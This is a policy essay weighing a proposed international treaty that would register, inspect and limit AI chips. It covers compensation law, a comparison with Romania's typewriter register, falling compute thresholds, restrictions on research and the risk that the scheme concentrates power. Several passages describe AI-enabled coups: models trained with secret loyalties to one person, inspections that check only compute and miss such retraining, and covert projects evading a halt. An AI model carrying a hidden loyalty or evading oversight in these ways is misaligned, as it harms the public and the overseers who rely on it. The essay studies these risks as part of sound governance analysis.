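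The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the US government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". If the government took a university's 40 H100s by eminent domain, it would owe their market value at that time, which would probably be less than the $1.2 million they cost new in mid-2025. Owners normally receive nothing for lost profits.

It is less clear whether the government would owe anything for making the university move its chips. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes physical possession of movable goods, even if the owners keep a right to some of the proceeds. The university could cite that decision, but the government could answer that the university still owned the chips and used them every day, and that the host was only holding them for the university.

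Requiring data centers to admit inspectors and cameras raises a separate takings question. In 1982, the Supreme Court ruled that a cable television company's small box on a landlord's roof was a taking because it occupied the property permanently. The Court suggested that the answer might differ if the landlord owned the equipment, so Congress might require data centers to buy their own cameras. In 2021, the Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers access to farms, but it distinguished that access from reasonable health and safety inspections that a business must accept to get a license. A duty to house other people's servers looks more like the cable box than like those inspections. Large operators would probably demand compensation for it, though a fair regulated rent might be enough.

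Owners forced to switch off their chips might have a weaker claim to compensation than they expected. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would take more essential jobs. The mine owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled against them, partly because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. In such cases, courts weigh the owner's loss and reasonable expectations against the nature of the government's action. The owner of 100,000 idle H100s could argue that the shutdown had idled $3.1 billion of hardware, but the government would reply that national security required it. Congress could pay owners more than the Constitution requires. This might be wise, because an owner who expects to lose everything has a strong reason to hide chips.

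## Is a register of computing hardware like the registers of typewriters in communist states?

A government that makes owners declare their chips learns who has computing power and where they keep it. Communist Romania kept a similar list of typewriters to help its police find the authors of anonymous leaflets. Opponents of chip registers could cite the Romanian list as a warning, though some popular accounts exaggerate the typewriter rules.

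### What Romania did

The best-known decree took effect on 28 April 1983, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. It required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police, and its stated purpose was to stop people from typing anti-Communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe's *Typewriters Declared "Deadly Weapons"* (1983) reports that owners took their machines to the local station, where the police "fingerprinted" them by taking samples of their type. The police gave permits to loyal citizens but refused them to people they considered enemies of the regime, whose typewriters they confiscated without compensation. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe was fiercely hostile to Ceaușescu, so its account should be read with some caution, but other sources also describe the type samples. Owners had to re-register every year and explain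 why they needed a typewriter, according to Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014).

The letters on each typewriter wear and shift in their own way, so police who found a leaflet could compare it with the samples on file and look up the owner. An owner could try to prevent a match by filing or bending the keys. An account from the Ceaușescu years, published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, describes yearly inspections to check that nobody had done so. The caption to Sighet Memorial's *Typewriters*, an exhibit at a Romanian museum about communist repression, gives the frequency as twice a year. Practice may have varied from place to place.

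Romania had done much the same 33 years before its 1983 law, although The Eighth Hungarian Tribe called that law unique in human history. CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950), an unevaluated intelligence report, describes an order to register typewriters and duplicating machines with the police. Consistent with this, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) listed "new restrictions" on typewriters and copying machines in April 1983. Romania did not ban private typewriters. The Associated Press says that shops did not sell them, but people who had one could keep it if the police agreed. The system ended when the regime fell in December 1989.

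### Other communist states

Romania registered private typewriters, but not every communist state did. Soviet authorities worried more about photocopiers, which offices kept in locked rooms and staff could use only with permission. Soviet citizens could generally own typewriters, and they used them with carbon paper to produce much of their samizdat, the underground literature that readers copied and passed on. One popular model, the Erika, came from East Germany. East Germany licensed printing, and its secret police, the Stasi, collected type samples to identify who wrote anonymous letters. Church groups there still duplicated critical newsletters, which they marked for internal church use.

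Poland registered printing equipment. A government regulation required owners of certain machines, and even workshops that made rubber stamps, to register again by the end of 1984. Poland still had the largest underground press in the Soviet bloc, partly because its printers used smuggled and homemade equipment that was not registered.

Samizdat was weaker in Romania than in other communist countries. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* attributes this to Romania's political police, the most repressive in the bloc, and mentions the typewriter register among their tools. Nobody knows how much the register contributed by itself. Poland's experience suggests that a list of machines does little to suppress samizdat unless people also fear the police who keep it.

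### The case for the comparison

Chips, like typewriters, are a means of expression and research. A newspaper might use its own chips to search leaked documents with a model that no cloud company can inspect, and a university might use them to study government propaganda. A register made to prevent superintelligence would give the government the addresses and serial numbers of these chips, updated every 90 days under the MIRI draft. Even if the treaty's negotiators had good motives, a later government could use the same list to decide which owners to investigate first.

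A register of computing hardware could also outlast the people who designed its safeguards. Romania first ordered typewriter owners to register in 1950, 15 years before Ceaușescu came to power.

In one respect, the MIRI draft would go further than Romania did. The Romanian police had samples of each machine's type but did not see every page people typed on it. Inspectors at a declared data center would continuously monitor what the chips were doing, although the narrowest methods would not show them the content of the computations. A register of chips alone would be less intrusive than a register of typewriters with type samples. A trained model carries no mark of the chip that produced it, so the police could not use the register to trace an anonymous chatbot to its maker.

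### The reply, and the price of the threshold

Scher and colleagues can answer that Romania registered typewriters, which were cheap and used for ordinary writing, whereas their threshold of 16 H100-equivalents covers hardware that cost about $500,000 in mid-2025 and that very few individuals own. If Anyone Builds It adds that nobody would cross the threshold by keeping a few old gaming consoles. People with smaller machines could write, publish and run existing models on them without telling anyone.

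This is a good reply for private individuals in 2025, but the threshold is lower than the $500,000 figure suggests. The draft's definition of an AI chip can include hardware made for other purposes, and a cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card launched in January 2025 for $1,999, has 32 gigabytes. Forty-one of them in one building would exceed the limit and cost about $82,000, though they would be only about as fast as nine H100s. A large gaming café or a university teaching laboratory could own that many. Negotiators could exempt such places, but a cheater might then open a gaming café to qualify for the exemption.

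The reply also works less well for Belfield's registry, which would include people who own a single advanced chip.

A treaty could reduce the risk of misuse by barring the police from using the register for other purposes, and by making registration automatic so that officials could not deny it to critics. Scher and colleagues mention narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as possible safeguards. A government that ignored its own laws could still copy the list.

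### How long would 16 chips stay the threshold?

The more serious difficulty is that the threshold may have to fall as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If that computation falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the threshold after *t* years would be

*N* = 16 / 3^*t* H100-equivalents.

The computing limit would be 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four. The fourth-year limit is about 195 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at about 210 trillion in the comparable mode. Owning one gaming card from 2025 would therefore subject someone to monitoring. If the memory limit fell at the same rate, it would be about 16 gigabytes after four years, which many cheaper cards already have.

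If the threshold stayed at 16 chips instead, a run that takes owners two years at the start would take them about nine days four years later.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed halves every 5 to 14 months, a fall of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

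| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Threshold after four years (H100-equivalents) | Time until one RTX 5090 exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.5 | 7.3 years |
| 3-fold | 0.2 | 3.9 years |
| 4-fold | 0.06 | 3.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 0.02 | 2.6 years |

At any of these rates, the threshold would cover hardware in ordinary homes within a decade. Gaming cards will also get faster, so this would happen sooner.

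Progress could be slower than this for small owners, since some improvements may only help in very large training runs. An agreement that left researchers with fewer chips for experiments would probably slow the discovery of new methods too. MIRI allowed for one or two years of progress when it chose its training limits, so the threshold might not need to fall as soon as the agreement begins.

But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold. Another invention like that would cut the threshold from 16 H100s to about two, and inspectors might have little warning. Entirely different approaches to AI might need so much less computing power that counting chips would hardly help.

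Scher and colleagues do not want to monitor home computers. They are unsure whether it is possible, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable". Monitoring them would bring their scheme closest to Romania's register of typewriters, because the government would need to know about machines that people keep at home and use for many things besides AI.

### Restricting research instead

To stop the algorithms from improving, Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict research that makes AI models more capable or cheaper to train, including work on how to run finished models. It would also restrict research into making chips that nobody could track, and the design of more efficient AI chips, because a data center that used less electricity would be easier to hide. If consumer hardware became good enough at training to threaten verification, the restrictions could extend to research on that.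 They could also cover approaches outside machine learning, such as AI modeled on the brain.

Article IX describes how governments would enforce this. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, told them what was off limits and punished violations. Anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have a secure way to report it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, perhaps with someone from the researchers' own government present. The officials could also monitor those researchers' employment and place auditors inside organizations that did similar work.

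Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be very hard to find, and its work could most undermine a system based on counting chips.

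The main precedent is nuclear research. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment permits this. In 1979, the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI researchers would have a further argument, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

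Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. Until 1996, the United States classified it as a military technology and restricted its export, yet strong encryption software spread around the world. AI methods are similarly easy to copy, many are already public, and inspectors cannot withdraw a better training algorithm once someone has published it.

The restrictions would do considerable harm to free inquiry even if they worked. A method that lets a model learn from less data could help doctors study a rare disease, and one that makes models cheaper to run would save electricity. Both could fall under the ban because they could also help someone train a more powerful model on a few chips. Researchers unsure what the ban covered might avoid whole subjects, particularly if the penalties were severe. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit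 of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and hope that the harm outside AI would be negligible, though restrictions within AI might have to be fairly broad. They also point to gentler methods. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. After the Cold War, an international center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Governments could begin by withholding funding and discouraging publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

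The typewriter comparison fits the research restrictions better than it fits the register of chips. Romania registered typewriters to control what people wrote. Article VIII would directly control some of what researchers may write, and Article IX would have officials keep track of the people who might write such material. The purpose of these articles is very different from Romania's, but a scientist could still lose the freedom to publish a paper on a faster algorithm.

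Negotiators could protect private owners by setting a permanent minimum for the threshold. A minimum of four H100-equivalents would keep nearly all home computers out of the system, although the memory limit would need a minimum too. If research continued and progress stayed at threefold a year, the threshold would reach that minimum in about 15 months. After that, unmonitored owners could train more capable models each year, and the parties would have to decide whether to accept this.

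## Does consolidation create a more dangerous concentration of power than it prevents?

The comparison with typewriters is about what a government could do to individual owners. Critics of consolidation also fear that someone could use the whole system to seize a country, or that a ruler could use it to stay in power permanently. MIRI fears that an unrestricted AI race would end the same way, so the two sides disagree about which danger is greater.

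### Why critics expect abuse

People seeking power would have good reason to try to capture an agency that could find, inspect and stop every large cluster. The LessWrong post *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable* argues that whoever ran such a system would have great power, because the controls would have to be severe and computing power is so important. The post also argues that now is an especially bad time to build one, because democracies are weakening and politicians could abuse the system more easily.

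The author also rejects the comparison with uranium. Inspectors can check that uranium goes only into power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips do general-purpose work, so inspectors can't check how they are used without looking into what businesses and individuals are doing. The author, who reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses and concluded that there probably wasn't one. That may be too pessimistic about limits on training, which inspectors could enforce partly with power readings and slow links between chips. The objection is much harder to answer for rules about how people use existing models.

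In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose doubts that anyone could establish a global pause. She thinks that even a successful one would do more harm than good, because the institutions enforcing it would make "permanent global tyranny" too likely.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, reduce competition and create single points of failure. If many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as worm writers did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also expect enforcement to become harsher as training gets cheaper. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that AI controls, unlike nuclear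 controls, could need rebuilding every few years and could permanently expand government power over what people build, publish and research.

Only part of this applies to consolidation, which by itself does not limit who may use existing models. But the point about harsher enforcement applies closely, because the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold would have to fall if algorithms kept improving.

Governments also tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. In November 1979, President Carter declared a national emergency over the American hostages in Iran. Iran freed them in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the declaration more than 40 years later. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades.

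### A monopoly with 1 percent of the chips

A government that exempted its own data centers would need few chips to get far ahead of everyone else. Suppose a country has five million H100-equivalents and its government exempts 50,000 of them for national security. At the speed assumed for a seized data center, those chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 117 days. Under the MIRI draft, everyone else would have to stop at 10^24 FLOP, so the government could soon have the only new frontier model in the country. In today's market, the same run would give it little advantage, since Google alone has about 100 times as many chips.

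The MIRI draft does not allow such an exemption, although it would permit lighter checks at sensitive sites. Checks at those sites matter because an unfair exemption would be far more dangerous under a strict limit than under a loose one. A strict limit removes the private competitors who would otherwise keep up with the exempt party.

### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group could use such an advantage. People who want to seize power have always needed many helpers, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need far fewer helpers.

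Davidson and his coauthors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

Consolidation would most affect exclusive access. The number of AI systems a group can run at once depends on how many chips it has. Plotters with access to the register could find the chips that parliament, newspapers and regional governments relied on and shut them down, while keeping their own running.

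Inspection could also make exclusive access harder to get. Davidson and his coauthors want several independent institutions to share access to the most capable systems and to oversee the projects that build them. Foreign inspectors in a defense ministry's data center would provide some of that oversight. The president could not promote or prosecute them, and expelling them would alert other governments. The scheme could therefore help or hinder a coup, depending largely on whether inspectors had full access to the state's own facilities.

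Inspectors would be less useful against disloyal models. A small amount of further training, far below the MIRI draft's limits, could probably make an existing model obey one person, and inspectors who checked only the amount of computation would not notice. However, a halt would keep models from becoming more capable, which would limit what a disloyal one could do.

### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues concede the risk of abuse but expect a race to be more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Those people might have economic and military power that no one could match, with little public oversight and few ways to remove them. An agreement would give governments time to set up institutions to govern such a system. They also point out that much of their proposal has precedents, since the US government already conducts extensive surveillance,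 controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

A 2026 case supports the point that governments already have power over AI. According to an article in Persuasion by Andrea Miotti, whose organization ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to disable both. The government did not need a chip register for this because Anthropic obeyed the law. A register would add most to the government's power over owners who resisted or whom it could not otherwise find.

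### Would a race leave a few people in control?

MIRI's argument assumes that one developer would get far ahead of the rest. Whether that happens depends on how AI progress accelerates. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and an advocate of decentralized technology, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI developers' relative power stays the same if they all grow exponentially, but the leader pulls away if the growth rate itself rises. He added that a sudden breakthrough could let whoever made it take over.

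Suppose one developer starts 10 percent ahead of another. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays 10 percent ahead. Now suppose each developer's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, because better AI speeds up its research. When the follower's capability has doubled, the leader is 22 percent ahead. When the follower's capability has grown tenfold, the leader is 11 times as capable as the follower. Real developers also copy each other, hire each other's staff and run short of chips, all of which would slow the growth of the lead.

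The developer would also have to be able to control what it built. Scher and colleagues say that an *aligned* superintelligence, one that does what its makers want, could give those makers unrivaled power. But they also think nobody is on track to solve alignment in time. If they are right, a race would probably end with no one in control, because a small group would get the chance to rule only if alignment were solved.

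A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the chance that someone builds superintelligence if there is no agreement, *a* the chance that its makers can control it, and *k* the chance that a small group then uses it to take power permanently. Let *h* be the chance that the agreement prevents all this, and assume that if it fails, the danger is the same as before. The agreement then lowers the risk that someone seizes power only if *m*, the extra risk of a takeover that the scheme itself creates, satisfies

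*m* < *h* × *s* × *a* × *k*.

The table sets *h* and *k* at 50 percent. All the numbers are illustrations, because nobody has measured any of them.

| View of superintelligence | *s* | *a* | Largest *m* that still lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, but hard to control | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Near and controllable | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Distant, but controllable | 10% | 80% | 2% |

People who share MIRI's pessimism about alignment would therefore gain about as little protection from tyranny under the agreement as skeptics would. They would still have a strong reason to support it, because on these numbers it would cut the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence by 36 percentage points. MIRI's reply about one to ten people should be most persuasive to readers who, unlike MIRI, think the leading companies may well succeed at alignment.

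### If the halt fails or ends

The halt also has to hold. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers a secret project that keeps improving its algorithms while the leading developer pauses. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, a project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half.

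Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, unless AI automates much of the research. He thinks a large coalition could gain at least a few years by controlling chips. He is much less confident about a halt of several decades, because governments would struggle to verify restrictions on research. Surveillance thorough enough to rule out illicit research everywhere would frighten him much more than chip monitoring. The danger of abuse would therefore probably grow the longer the halt lasted.

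A failed agreement could also leave power more concentrated than before. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between letting a covert project get ahead and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. By then the chips would be in known sites, many private developers might have closed, and the governments hosting the sites could take over the race. The rough calculation above omits this risk, so it is probably too favorable to the agreement.

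A successful agreement could still lead to a concentration of power. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution as one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Whoever ran that project might eventually control the technology that the agreement had kept from private companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might also insist on a solution to the concentration of power before development resumed, but they do not say what it would be.

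Carlsmith explains why rival governments might end up with a single project. Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies planes built by others. The United States and China have no neutral regulator between them, and each would expect any secrets it disclosed to leak to the other. They could avoid that problem by sharing everything in one project, or a dominant country could impose its own rules on everyone. Carlsmith worries more about these outcomes than about a regulator's power to tell companies to stop. A complete halt would avoid them for as long as it lasted.

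### Milder rules as the alternative

MIRI compares its agreement with a race, but governments have other choices. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest measures that would be worth having even if AI turned out to be less dangerous than they fear. One of their five criteria is that a measure should not set up a new regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. A measure should also slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

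Consolidation would have trouble meeting the first of these criteria, because it would create a large apparatus whose records and powers a later government could use against its opponents. It might do better on the second, since people could keep using existing models, although some owners would have to move or switch off their chips.

Fist and colleagues would start by getting more information about what AI companies are doing. They want companies to disclose how far they have automated their research and to publish the principles they train their models to follow. They also cite a bill from July 2026 that would make companies report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such rules could make it harder for a company's leaders to build a secret loyalty into a model or to keep a much more capable model to themselves, and they would not give the government a new list of chips to seize.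 But they would not stop a company that complied from building a superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, for example by paying people who find software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also favor competition and open models, which more people could use for defense. They concede that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend that governments be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

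Scher and colleagues answer that governments may not recognize the danger in time. If a company had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people ran it, which would be more invasive than limiting training. On this view, mild rules now could lead to much harsher ones later. As something of a compromise, Fist and colleagues would fund better verification technology now so that governments could make an agreement later if they needed one. This would delay building the apparatus, but it would not help if the danger arrived before the technology was ready.

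### Comparing three designs

How easily a scheme can be abused depends on where the chips are, who owns them, who uses them and who can stop them from running. The table compares three designs.

| | National sites under inspection | Pooled international site | Dispersed chips with central keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A limited number of sites in each country | One site | Thousands of buildings |
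| Ownership | Mostly unchanged | Shared among member governments | Unchanged |
| Who decides on use | Owners, within the treaty's limits | The body that runs the site | Owners, on conditions that the key holders set |
| Who can stop the chips | The host government; others by force or by remote control | The operator and the host government | The key holders, everywhere at once |
| Who could gain most by capturing it | A national leader | The host government or a group of members | Anyone who gets the keys |

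National sites put the chips in fewer places but largely don't change who owns them. They would mostly help a leader who already controlled the police and the courts, because he would have fewer buildings to occupy. Inspecting state facilities on the same terms as others is the most important safeguard, since it would make it harder for him to train a superior model in secret. Inspectors could report their findings to the country's own legislature as well as to foreign governments. Several sites would help against a rebellious general who could reach only one, but not against a national government that could reach them all.

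A pooled site would concentrate all four kinds of power. Its foreign staff would make it harder for a single leader to use the site in secret, but countries that had given up their own chips would depend on it completely. Its operators could also abuse it. If they diverted 1 percent of a pool of five million H100-equivalents, they would have 50,000, as many as the government in the earlier example. Dividing the pool among several countries would limit what any one host could seize. To guard against abuse by the operators, the members could have one body run the machines and another allot computing time, with outside auditors checking both.

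Leaving chips dispersed but giving a central body the keys would concentrate the power to stop them without changing where they are or who owns them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. If the body in control could stop some owners' chips and spare others', it could give its allies a monopoly, even if it had no chips or AI of its own.

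Buterin's essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025) proposed a way to limit this power. Large-scale AI hardware would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could withhold them from one company or country while its rivals carried on. He suggested this as an emergency measure that could reduce the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

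An all-or-nothing switch would be much less useful to a tyrant because it would disable his own AI along with everyone else's, unless he had chips without the control. But it also could not target a single cheater, and it would shut down chips in hospitals as well as AI laboratories. It would suit a global emergency better than everyday enforcement, for which a treaty would still need selective controls, with the keys shared among several governments.

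### Splitting authority and setting expiry dates

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting expiry dates. For example, one body could keep the register, another could decide whether an owner had broken the rules, and a third could hold the keys needed to stop chips remotely. Someone who took control of the register would then know where the chips were but could not stop them. Dividing oversight would help little if one government appointed all three bodies. The MIRI draft would need substantial changes to divide authority, because it gives one agency both the register and the power to order chips shut off.

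Expiry dates work better when the people who use a power cannot renew it themselves. Presidents can renew the emergency over Iran on their own. By contrast, when Congress gave the FBI broader access to business records in 2001, it set an expiry date that only Congress could extend. It did so several times, but the power lapsed in March 2020 when lawmakers failed to agree on another extension. The FBI could still use it in investigations that had already begun.

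A chip treaty could require national legislatures to renew any remote shutdown powers and the monitoring of researchers every few years. The limits on training could not safely lapse this way, so there would still be a reason to keep inspectors and a register until the halt ended.
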